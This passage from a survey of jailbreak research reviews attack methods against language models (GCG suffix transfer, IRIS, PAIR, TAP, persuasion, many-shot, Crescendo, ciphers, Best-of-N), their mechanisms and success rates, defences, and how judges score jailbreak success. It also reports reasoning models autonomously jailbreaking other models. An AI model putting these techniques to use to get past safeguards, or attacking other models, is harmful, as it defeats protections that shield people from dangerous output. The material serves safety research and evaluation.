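Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, seem to say the opposite. They ran GCG on 50 requests, using one model and one request at a time, and then tried each suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded 34% of the time on the requests they were built for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Choosing the best suffix also raised the highest transfer rate to Vicuna from 50% to 94%, and to one version of Mistral from 22% to 82%. Transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3 stayed low.

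Oddly, a suffix can work better on other requests than on the one it was made for. Huang and colleagues found that this happens partly because repeating a search with different random choices gives very different results, and partly because some requests consistently lead to better suffixes than others. They also suspected that making the model begin its reply agreeably is a poor goal for the search.

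*AnchorRep* (2026) gives some support to this last idea. It tested 15 suffixes from five models on requests they were not built for. Suffixes that counted as failures by GCG's loss worked better than those that counted as successes. Suffixes with a loss of 1.5 or more succeeded 71.3% of the time, and the best, with a loss of 2.04, succeeded 93.1% of the time. On Mistral-7B, suffixes from only ten steps of search worked on 30% of new requests. Zou and colleagues had similarly seen transfer to commercial models decline in the second half of a long search. The sample is small, but it appears that a longer search can fit a suffix too closely to one request or model.

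The findings of Meade and Huang conflict less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of the suffixes were strongly universal and transferable, so an average over three runs would often include none of them. They also chose the best suffixes after testing all 50 on the same requests and target model, so the figures above are a best case. For an attacker, though, the best case may matter more than the average, because one good suffix is enough.

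A second experiment used 50 new requests to test suffixes built on Llama 3 against OpenAI's models. It included IRIS, a change to the search that also suppresses an internal signal associated with refusal. AutoDAN here means the version by Liu and colleagues. The table shows the success rate of one suffix or prompt per attack.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
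| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

Unmodified GCG hardly transferred to the newer models, consistent with Meade and colleagues' findings. The highest rates came from AutoDAN with IRIS, which starts from a handwritten jailbreak. Its rates were lower on another test set, HarmBench, at 56% for GPT-4o and 26% for GPT-4. An attack built on a small open model could therefore transfer to the commercial models of 2024, but most of that success did not come from the kind of suffix Zou and colleagues had introduced.

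### Attacks that use output probabilities

An attacker who can see a commercial model's output probabilities may not need transfer. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used random search, which makes a random change to the suffix and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with "Sure". This takes many queries but no gradients. They combined the suffix with a handwritten template and started some searches from suffixes that had worked on easier requests. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported success on every test request to Llama 2.

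The random search shows that an attacker doesn't need GCG's gradient-based shortlist if the template has already brought the model close to answering. The search can't run directly on services that hide the probabilities, as Anthropic's did for Claude.

### Larger and newer models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to notice an attack. Huang and colleagues tried AutoDAN with IRIS on several of them. A single prompt built on Llama 3 succeeded on 48% of requests to OpenAI's o1-preview, 54% to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. Counting a request as a success if any of 50 prompts worked raised the rates to between 78% and 100%. Unmodified GCG failed on every request to o3-mini, even with 50 suffixes. Reasoning did not protect these early models from fluent attacks, and it may have had little to do with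 their resistance to gibberish, since GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, resisted it nearly as well.

The best evidence on later models concerns prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) built GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used them to try to make AI agents carry out an attacker's task. The suffixes worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suffixes built for several tasks worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

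The suffixes transferred much better within the Qwen family, where they succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time. A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters followed the injected instructions in 24.4% of single-task tests, and its reasoning version did so in 21.7%. Size and reasoning seem to have protected models less than coming from a different developer did. These rates cover only cases where the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B. Rates for jailbreaks could also differ, because an agent can follow an injected instruction without overriding a refusal.

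Even if suffixes from other models transfer poorly to a model, one built using its own weights may still work. The 2025 attack on gpt-oss-20b, for instance, searched for a suffix directly on that model and succeeded.

CyberScoop's interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026) points to stronger transfer. In it, Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI discusses jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The episode's summary doesn't specify the models or the kind of jailbreak. Fredrikson helped develop GCG, so he may be describing the 2023 results. Another possible explanation is that fluent prompts transfer where gibberish fails.

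### What happens inside the model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in these numbers that is associated with refusal. As Huang and colleagues describe the method, researchers average the numbers for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, then take the difference between the two averages. If a prompt moves the numbers far in this direction, the model is likely to refuse.

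Suppose the state has only two numbers and the refusal direction is (1, 0). A state of (5, 2) has a refusal component of 5. Removing that component gives (0, 2), which leaves the second number unchanged.

Researchers can test whether the direction causes refusals by removing it from the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) took the direction from one model, converted it to fit another and removed it there. This raised the share of successful attacks much as removing the second model's own direction did. When a direction from Mamba was removed from Mistral, which has a different architecture, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% when a random direction was removed. This is causal evidence about refusal, though the experiment did not involve suffixes. It also suggests that attacks might transfer partly because different models seem to represent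 refusal in related ways.

IRIS uses the refusal direction to optimize suffixes. It adds a penalty to GCG's loss whenever the direction is active, and it replaces "Sure, here's" as the target with an answer that the model gave after researchers had removed the direction. On Llama 3, this raised the success rate from 2% to 58%. With the usual opening as the target, the rate was still 50%, so the penalty probably accounts for most of the gain. This is good evidence that a suffix can work by suppressing the refusal signal, though it doesn't show that ordinary GCG suffixes work the same way.

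Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, built 1,200 ordinary suffixes on Gemma 2, a small Google model, and tested them with 741 harmful requests. Their explanation centres on the special tokens right after the suffix, which end the user's message and open the assistant's turn. The model updates the internal states of these tokens using attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

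Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to these special tokens. Almost all the jailbreaks then failed, whereas blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only sometimes stopped them. The attacks still failed when the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Sure", so the suffix must do more than produce the agreeable opening that GCG searches for.

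They also tried the reverse, replacing the attention output at the special tokens in failed attacks with the output from a successful attack on the same request. In most cases, the model then answered. Both experiments change one part of the computation, so they give causal evidence that the suffix acts mainly through these few tokens.

To compare suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last special token. Write c for the contribution of one part and v for the sum of all contributions. The part's dominance is

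dominance = (c · v) / (v · v).

If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request contributes (1, −1), the sum is (4, 0). The suffix has a dominance of 12/16 = 0.75 and the request has 0.25. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added texts, including a handwritten jailbreak instruction. In some layers, GCG suffixes accounted for nearly all of the output and the harmful request for almost none.

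More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62) in the layer where it was strongest. The pattern also appeared in attacks that the model refused, so it isn't simply a result of the model starting to comply. This evidence is correlational, so some other property could make a suffix both dominant and universal.

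Two more experiments make a causal link more plausible. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward attention from the suffix to the special tokens. The share of requests on which an average suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. On Qwen2.5 it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, an increase close to the margin of error.

They then weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the special tokens, whether or not the message contained an attack. On prompt sets chosen so that about 60% of attacks worked, the attack success rate fell to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The researchers did not test attackers who knew about this defence, and the largest of the three models had only 8 billion parameters.

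The attention result may also explain how ordinary suffixes avoid activating the refusal direction. If little information about the harmful request reaches the tokens just before the answer, the model is less likely to produce the refusal signal there. Ben-Tov and colleagues propose this link, but they measured how strongly the suffix affects those tokens, not which internal directions it amplifies.

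## 2023 to 2026: rewriting, conversation and repeated sampling

Searching for a suffix usually requires a model's weights, or at least its output probabilities. From late 2023, researchers also automated attacks that only require sending text and reading the replies, which any customer can do. Most of these attacks use ordinary language, so perplexity filters do little to stop them.

### Models that rewrite the request

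In the fake news study, a language model could reword most of the prompts that participants had given up on. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, had already automated this kind of rewording. Their method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), uses one language model to attack another:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and writes a prompt meant to get an answer to it.
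2. The target model replies to the prompt.
3. A judge, also a language model, decides whether the reply is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the attacker model gets the reply and the verdict, assesses what to improve and writes a new prompt.

The attacker model is given its earlier attempts, but the target model receives each prompt in a new conversation. PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 prompts per request. The attacker model's instructions suggest role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. Role-play worked best, and alone it produced 82 jailbreaks for Vicuna, compared with 88 for the full method.

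On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time on Vicuna, 73% on Google's Gemini Pro, 51% on GPT-3.5 and 48% on GPT-4. It did badly on Llama 2 (4%) and on two Claude models (3% and 0%). Successful attacks took an average of 10 to 56 queries, depending on the model. On Vicuna, PAIR took about 34 seconds and cost about three cents per request. GCG tested about 256,000 candidates per request, which took 1.8 hours on a specialized chip.

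These averages make PAIR look more efficient than it is because they leave out the failures. On GPT-4, the 48 successes averaged 23.7 queries each, but the 52 failures presumably used all 90, which makes about 121 queries per success. The queries also differ. GCG runs its queries on the attacker's own copy of a model, where no company can see them, and each one only computes a loss. PAIR has the target write a full reply and also runs the attacker model and the judge. Even so, GCG needs more than a thousand times as many queries as PAIR.

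Much of PAIR's benefit seems to come from trying many different openings rather than from refinement. The first two rounds were the most likely to produce a jailbreak, and in very long exchanges the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The choice of attacker model also mattered. Against Vicuna, the open-weight model Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, while GPT-3.5 succeeded on only 69%, perhaps because its safety training made it less likely to write attacks.

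*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis et al., 2023) turned PAIR into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it has kept, and an evaluator model discards variations that no longer match the original request. If the request is how to cut down a stop sign, for example, the evaluator would discard a prompt about repairing a fallen one, because the target's answer would be useless. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, keeps the ten whose replies score highest and repeats the process for up to ten rounds.

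The table shows success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4, and the average number of queries per request. The averages include requests on which the attack failed.

| Target model | PAIR, success | PAIR, queries | TAP, success | TAP, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
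| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

Branching and the check for off-topic prompts both helped. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times per request and counted any success. Without the check, it succeeded on 72% and needed an average of 55.4 queries, partly because useless prompts could crowd out useful ones.

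Access to weights still helped against Llama 2, where Mehrotra and colleagues list a 54% success rate for GCG. But the 2024 revision of the PAIR paper, which used different requests and a more conservative judge, reports only 2% for GCG on the same model.

Chao and colleagues tested two defences, a perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, which makes ten copies of a prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each at random and combines the results. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 56% to 5% and PAIR's from 88% to 39%. The filter cut GCG's to 3% but PAIR's only to 81%. A few typos can break a suffix found by search because it depends on its exact tokens, whereas a story keeps its meaning.

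The researchers had built these prompts on unprotected models, so an attacker who adapted to the defence might do better. TAP could adapt in a test with Llama Guard, which replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. TAP's success rate fell only from 90% to 84% on GPT-4, and from 60% to 44% on Claude 3 Opus.

A model that resists one kind of attack may be weak against another. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks with 510 harmful requests in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. DeepSeek's models partly resisted a version of TAP but were more vulnerable to handwritten prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent.

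### Persuasion

PAIR's attacker model mostly has to come up with its own arguments. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, instead used 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as logical appeals and expert endorsements. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reword a request using any technique they specified. Their first training set contained 120 rewordings of a single harmful request, but the resulting model could reword other requests.

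"How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them" (2024) used persuasion techniques to turn 42 harmful requests into 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests when they were asked plainly. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of request. Threats, which users of DAN 5.0 had credited with keeping ChatGPT in character, generally did worse.

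In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewording model on 230 prompts that had worked and gave it 50 requests from AdvBench. It succeeded on at least 92% of them against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "in 10 trials". Each trial went through up to 40 techniques, stopping when one worked, so the attacker could send up to 400 prompts per request. With three trials, or up to 120 prompts, the success rate was 88% on GPT-4, 68% on Llama 2 and 0% on two Claude models.

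The Llama 2 result stands out because PAIR reached only 30% in the same comparison and GCG 16%. Persuasion also worked sooner on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues suggested that a more capable model understands an argument better and so is easier to persuade. They suspected that Claude resisted because Anthropic had trained it partly on feedback from a model, but they did not test this.

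Having a language model rephrase each prompt before it reached the target model was the most effective existing defence tested on GPT-4. This cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 60% on GPT-4 and to 34% on Llama 2, but it also alters harmless requests. Defences that inserted, swapped or replaced random characters lowered the rate by at most 18 percentage points and had no effect on Llama 2.

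### Many examples in one prompt

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given a few English sentences with French translations, for instance, a model will usually translate the next sentence. Anil and colleagues (2024) used this ability in an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) describes and partly replicates. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant answering questions it should refuse, then adds the real question. With enough examples, the model continues the pattern and answers that question too.

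Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law across several models and types of jailbreak. If p is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, then

−log p ≈ C × n^(−α),

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. Suppose C is 8 and α is 0.5. With 4 examples, −log p is 4 and the probability is about 2%. With 64 examples, it is 1 and the probability is 37%. With 256, it is 0.5 and the probability is 61%. The replication found the same kind of curve on Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can use such a curve to estimate how a model would respond if its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, were larger. The law describes the probability of a given answer, so it doesn't directly predict an attack success rate.

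The attack needs no weights or probabilities, but it does need a long context window and a supply of harmful answers to use as examples. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, had trouble with both when they tried to reproduce it. A prompt with 128 examples came to 33,000 tokens, about four times the standard GPT-4's context window at the time, so they used a version with a larger window and cut the prompt to 100 examples. The public model meant to write the examples didn't produce usable ones, so they took them from an existing dataset.

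*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) treats the harmful examples as temporary fine-tuning that makes the model drift from its safety training. The proposed defence, SafeEnd, counters this drift with one fixed demonstration of safe behaviour. It requires neither training nor access to the model's weights, so an application's operator could add it to someone else's model.

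### Gradual escalation

Russinovich and colleagues' own attack, Crescendo, also relies on earlier text, but the target model writes most of it. The attacker starts with a harmless question related to the goal, then repeatedly asks the model to expand on something it has just written. If the model is trained to refuse jokes about cats, the attacker might ask about the history of animal humour, then about its usual subjects, and finally for an example of the third subject the model listed. None of these questions mentions a joke about cats, so a filter that reads only the user's messages has little evidence of the attack.

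Russinovich and colleagues tested whether the earlier turns mattered in a three-question conversation that led Llama 2 to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They measured how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal. The chance of compliance with the last question was 99.9% after both earlier questions and 17.3% without the first. It fell below 1% when the last question named the swear word instead of referring back to it, even after both earlier questions. The test covered only one conversation with one model, but it suggests that the model's own replies helped the attack and that the indirect wording was essential.

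The researchers then had GPT-4 run the attack automatically in conversations of up to ten turns. If the target refused, the program deleted the refused question from the conversation and tried another, as users of some chat apps can do by editing an earlier message. The table shows results on 50 AdvBench requests, with ten runs per request. GPT-4 judged the responses.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, any of ten | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, any of ten |
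|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

Crescendo did best on every measure, but the comparison may understate how well many-shot and PAIR work. The many-shot attack used fewer examples, taken from a substitute source. PAIR used GPT-4, a safety-trained model, as its attacker, and Chao and colleagues had got worse results with a safety-trained attacker than with an open one.

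Two defences that wrap each message in a reminder to behave safely made Crescendo less successful on some of the harder tasks. They had little effect on others, such as writing political misinformation. Crescendo regained some of its lost success when the attacker had more turns.

Circuit breakers, a stronger defence, train a model so that its internal states are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that, in earlier work, they cut the success rate of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still had a measured success rate of 54.2%. Some of these successes may be false positives, because the scoring model did not always agree with the researchers' definition of a jailbreak, but the researchers confirmed five by hand. The defence seems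 to have generalized poorly from single messages to conversations.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and the automated Crescendo attack both depend on a program that directs the attacker model at each step. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, left almost all of these decisions to the attacker model. They gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and one set of instructions, then let each talk to nine target models for ten turns without human intervention. The attackers could plan in private before each message.

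The study used 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of them also targets, rated each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, given for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success. The overall success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it is a poor measure of any one model's vulnerability. The share of requests for which at least one of the four attackers succeeded was 90% for DeepSeek-V3, 61.43% for GPT-4o, 34.29% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.86%, or two requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target had a success rate above 4.28%.

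Success rates varied just as much between attacking models. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, compared with 12.86% for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or lost track of its role as the attacker and argued for safety. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it recognized that the jailbreak had worked.

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to the attacking models' ability to plan, and warn of an "alignment regression" in which each new generation of models can break the safety training of earlier ones. But they did not run the same test with attacking models that lack reasoning, so it is unclear how much the planning added. The attacking models mostly flattered the target or claimed an educational purpose, tactics that largely matched suggestions in their instructions. The practical finding is better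 supported: a person with ordinary access to two commercial models and one page of instructions no longer needs expertise or special software to carry out an attack. The researchers did not test a defence, but they recommend training models to refuse to act as attackers, as DeepSeek-R1 occasionally did.

### Rare languages and ciphers

Other attacks keep the request's meaning but change its form. Like the Base64 attacks of 2023, they exploit mismatched generalization. Translation is the simplest example. *SELFDEFEND* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Deng and colleagues found models easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data, such as Zulu, than in widely used ones. The attacker needs only a translation program, but the model has to understand the language well enough to give a useful answer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, many replies merely translated the question.

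Wang and colleagues' defence has a second language model read each request while the first is answering, and look for a harmful passage or intention. They tested it on translated requests, handwritten prompts, GCG and model-written attacks. When both models were GPT-4, the attacks' average success rate fell by 88%, to 5%. With GPT-3.5, it fell by 66%, to 24%. GPT-4 also answered slightly fewer ordinary requests with the defence, a drop of 2.77%. A second model as capable as the first can read any language the first can, so it is the kind of safeguard Wei and colleagues had called for.

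Ciphers take the same idea further, since the attacker can invent one that no training data contains. An earlier study concluded that such ciphers could not work, and other researchers got around this limit by teaching models a cipher through a company's fine-tuning service. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that newer models can learn an invented cipher from the prompt alone, and that their refusals are weaker when they use it.

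With five samples per model, the attack succeeded every time on Claude Sonnet 4 and on a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and four times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though with little detail. It succeeded once on GPT-5.5 by itself and every time when combined with Crescendo. The companies' harmfulness classifiers did not stop the exchanges, which looked like gibberish. Three older or smaller models, including GPT-4.1, produced only vague or garbled text. The samples are tiny, but the results fit Wei and colleagues' prediction that new abilities would give attackers new routes.

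Rivasseau suggests that the cipher is hard enough to disrupt a model's safety training but not its tendency to help. The models may also never have learned to refuse in that form. The attack worked only with reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model first decodes the request into plain English and can then recognize it. Requiring models to reason is therefore a simple defence, although it doesn't help a classifier that sees only the encoded text. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, returns an error when a user tries to turn reasoning off.

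### Random noise and many tries

The simplest of the later attacks, described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), scrambles some of the letters in a request, changes others at random and mixes up the capitals, so that "How do I bake bread?" might become "hOw dO I bkae BresD?" If the model refuses, the attacker tries a new random version, up to N times. The method doesn't need an attacker model, a strategy or a cipher.

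HotFlip also altered characters, but it used gradients to find a few changes that worked. Best-of-N makes its changes at random and tries many versions. In SmoothLLM, random noise protects a model by breaking up a carefully built suffix. Best-of-N adds noise to a plain request, which has no such suffix to break, and some noisy versions happen to get past the refusal.

Hughes and colleagues tested 159 requests from HarmBench and checked by hand every response that their grading model flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without noise. The attack succeeded on 41% of them with up to 100 noisy versions of each request, and on 78% with up to 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50% with 100 versions, at a cost of $9, and on 89% with 10,000. The same approach worked with images of text in random fonts and colours, and with recordings randomly changed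 in speed and pitch.

The success rate rose predictably with N, following

−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model. A curve of this form through the two results for Claude has b ≈ 0.28, which means that each tenfold increase in N divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. It gives a success rate of 62% for 1,000 versions and 88% for 100,000. Using only the first 1,000 tries, Hughes and colleagues could predict the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

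*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this curve to averaging over many requests, each with repeated independent attempts. Easy requests succeed after a few attempts and hard ones after many more, so the average success rate keeps rising slowly. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that in any finite set of requests, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, faster than the power law predicts. This happens once the hardest request accounts for most of the remaining failures, which takes longer in larger sets. A power-law forecast that runs far beyond the data could therefore overestimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on every request.

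An unchanged request may work if the attacker sends it often enough, but adding noise helps a lot. With 500 tries, noisy requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as unchanged ones on the three models that Hughes and colleagues highlight. When the researchers resent a successful version, it worked only about 20% of the time. The noise seems to make a harmful answer more likely without making it the most likely one.

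Circuit breakers offered some protection. A Llama model trained with them complied with 52% of requests within 10,000 tries, compared with 94% for a similar model without them. A company could also watch for accounts that send thousands of garbled variations of one question. It would have to act quickly, because more than half of the successes on the Claude and GPT models came within the first 100 tries.

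## Deciding whether a jailbreak succeeded

A single test of Best-of-N can produce more than a million responses, far too many for people to read, so many studies rely on automatic judges. These judges make different mistakes and don't all apply the same criteria.

### Five criteria for success

Researchers have used at least five criteria, listed here from the least to the most demanding about content:

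1. The output matches a string chosen in advance.
2. The response contains no phrase typical of refusals.
3. The response attempts the task.
4. The response is specific and convincing.
5. The response would help someone do harm.

Suppose a school trains its chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a paper plane, and a pupil tries to jailbreak it. The "harm" is a plane that flies. The pupil might get any of these replies:

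- A dodge: "Let's get back to your history homework."
- A vague reply: "Sure, here's how to make a paper plane. Choose suitable paper, fold it correctly and throw it."
- A false reply: "Fold a sheet of A4 in half lengthwise three times, bend up the last 2 cm as a tail and throw it at 30 degrees."
- A reluctant reply: "I'm sorry, but I can't encourage this. If you must, fold a sheet of A4 in half lengthwise and open it. Fold the top corners to the crease, then fold the slanted edges to the crease. Fold the sheet in half again and turn down a wing on each side."

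| Criterion | Dodge | Vague | False | Reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "Sure, here's how" | no | yes | no | no |
| No refusal phrase | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attempts the task | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Specific and convincing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Helps the pupil make a plane | no | no | no | yes |

The five criteria give success rates of 25%, 75%, 75%, 50% and 25% over these four replies. The first and last give the same rate, but the first accepts only the vague reply and the last accepts only the reluctant one. The reluctant reply is the only one that would produce a plane that flies, but it fails both criteria that look for particular words. The false reply meets the fourth criterion only if the judge doesn't notice that the folded strip has no wings.

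### Matching words

An exact match works well when the attacker wants one particular output. In 2019, for example, Wallace and colleagues searched for a trigger that made a model answer "New York", so success could be checked without interpreting the output. Exact matching doesn't work for a request such as how to fold a paper plane, because many differently worded answers would count as success.

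In 2023, many studies instead used a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted any response without one as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes this method as inexpensive and fully reproducible but a weak proxy for whether the model complied. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the success rate could also change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the target model wrote. A longer response presumably has more room for a refusal phrase.

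Some studies used toxicity detectors, which look for offensive text. Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *JADES* that a model asked to insult one group might insult another, or just swear, and a detector would still count the jailbreak as a success. Detectors can also miss dangerous instructions, because these can be politely worded.

### Classifiers and model judges

A language model used as a judge can consider what a response means. To choose a judge for PAIR, Chao and colleagues compared several candidates on 100 prompts and responses, about half of them jailbreaks, that three experts had labelled. GPT-4's verdicts matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time. Those of the judge from the GCG study matched about 80% of the time, but it counted 23% of the failed attacks as successes. Another classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

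*JailbreakBench* (2024) describes a similar comparison on 300 examples, in which a rule-based judge agreed with the experts only 56.0% of the time. The benchmark uses Llama-3-70B as its judge because that model did about as well as GPT-4 and anyone can download its weights. People who submit attacks or defences may not use this judge in their methods, since the methods could then exploit its mistakes.

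Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to classify responses to HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests. The classifier counts a response as a success if the model carried out the task or clearly tried to, so a program full of bugs still counts. They also tested judges on difficult cases, such as a response that refuses at first and then complies, a random harmless paragraph, and an answer to a different harmful request. Many earlier judges did poorly on these cases.

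In *JailbreakBench*, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labellers 78.3% of the time. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), it agreed 82.0% of the time in one setting and 90.0% in another, more often than any other judge tested. These figures depend partly on the labellers' criteria. If the labellers count only useful answers as successes but the classifier counts any attempt to answer, they will disagree about vague replies even when both apply their criteria correctly.

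### Scoring the content

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a judge that also considers how good the answer is. A language model reads the original request and the response and decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the response is. The result is

score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

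which runs from 0 to 1. If the judge gave the reluctant reply a 5 for being specific and a 4 for being convincing, the score would be (5 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.875. The vague reply might get two 2s and score 0.25. The dodge would get 0, because the instructions tell the judge to treat an irrelevant response as a refusal.

The false reply shows a weakness of adding the two ratings. A judge that noticed the missing wings might rate the reply 1 for being convincing but 5 for being specific, which gives a score of 0.5. The judge could avoid this by marking the reply as a refusal, since a reply with nothing helpful in it also counts as one. But it is instructed to choose the higher rating when in doubt. Souly and colleagues tried ten qualities, including "articulate" and "useful", and kept the two that best predicted their own scores on 15 prompts.

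They then paid five people to rate responses from four models, one of which had no safety training. The table compares several judges with the median human rating on 1,361 responses, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase list | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| PAIR's judge prompt | +0.152 | 0.205 |
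| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 |

The phrase list overrated jailbreaks by almost half the scale, and its ranking correlated negatively with the human ranking. The moderation tool appears accurate mainly because it gave low scores to responses that people also considered harmless, but its average error was 0.761 on responses that people rated above zero. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well as StrongREJECT, even though it only checks whether the model attempted the harmful task. Nguyen and colleagues still used the StrongREJECT rubric in 2026.

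JADES, the judge that Chu and colleagues proposed, goes further and splits the request into at most five smaller questions. A language model gives each question a weight, removes irrelevant sentences from the response and matches the rest to the questions. It then scores each partial answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With weights w that add up to 1 and partial scores s,

total score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

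For the paper plane, the weights might be 0.2 for the material, 0.6 for the folds and 0.2 for the throw. The reluctant reply covers the first two fully and leaves out the third, so it scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8. The vague reply might get 0.25 for the material, 0 for the folds and 0.25 for the throw before weighting, which gives a weighted total of 0.1. Chu and colleagues count a total above 0.25 as at least a partial success and a total of 0.75 or more as a full one.

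Chu and colleagues used JADES to re-examine published attacks. The attack that combined a handwritten template with random search succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-3.5 according to JailbreakBench's judge, but on 69% according to JADES (55% partial successes and 14% full). The 14% figure is probably too low, because in a test JADES rated as partial 41% of the responses that people had labelled full successes.

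### Comparing the judges

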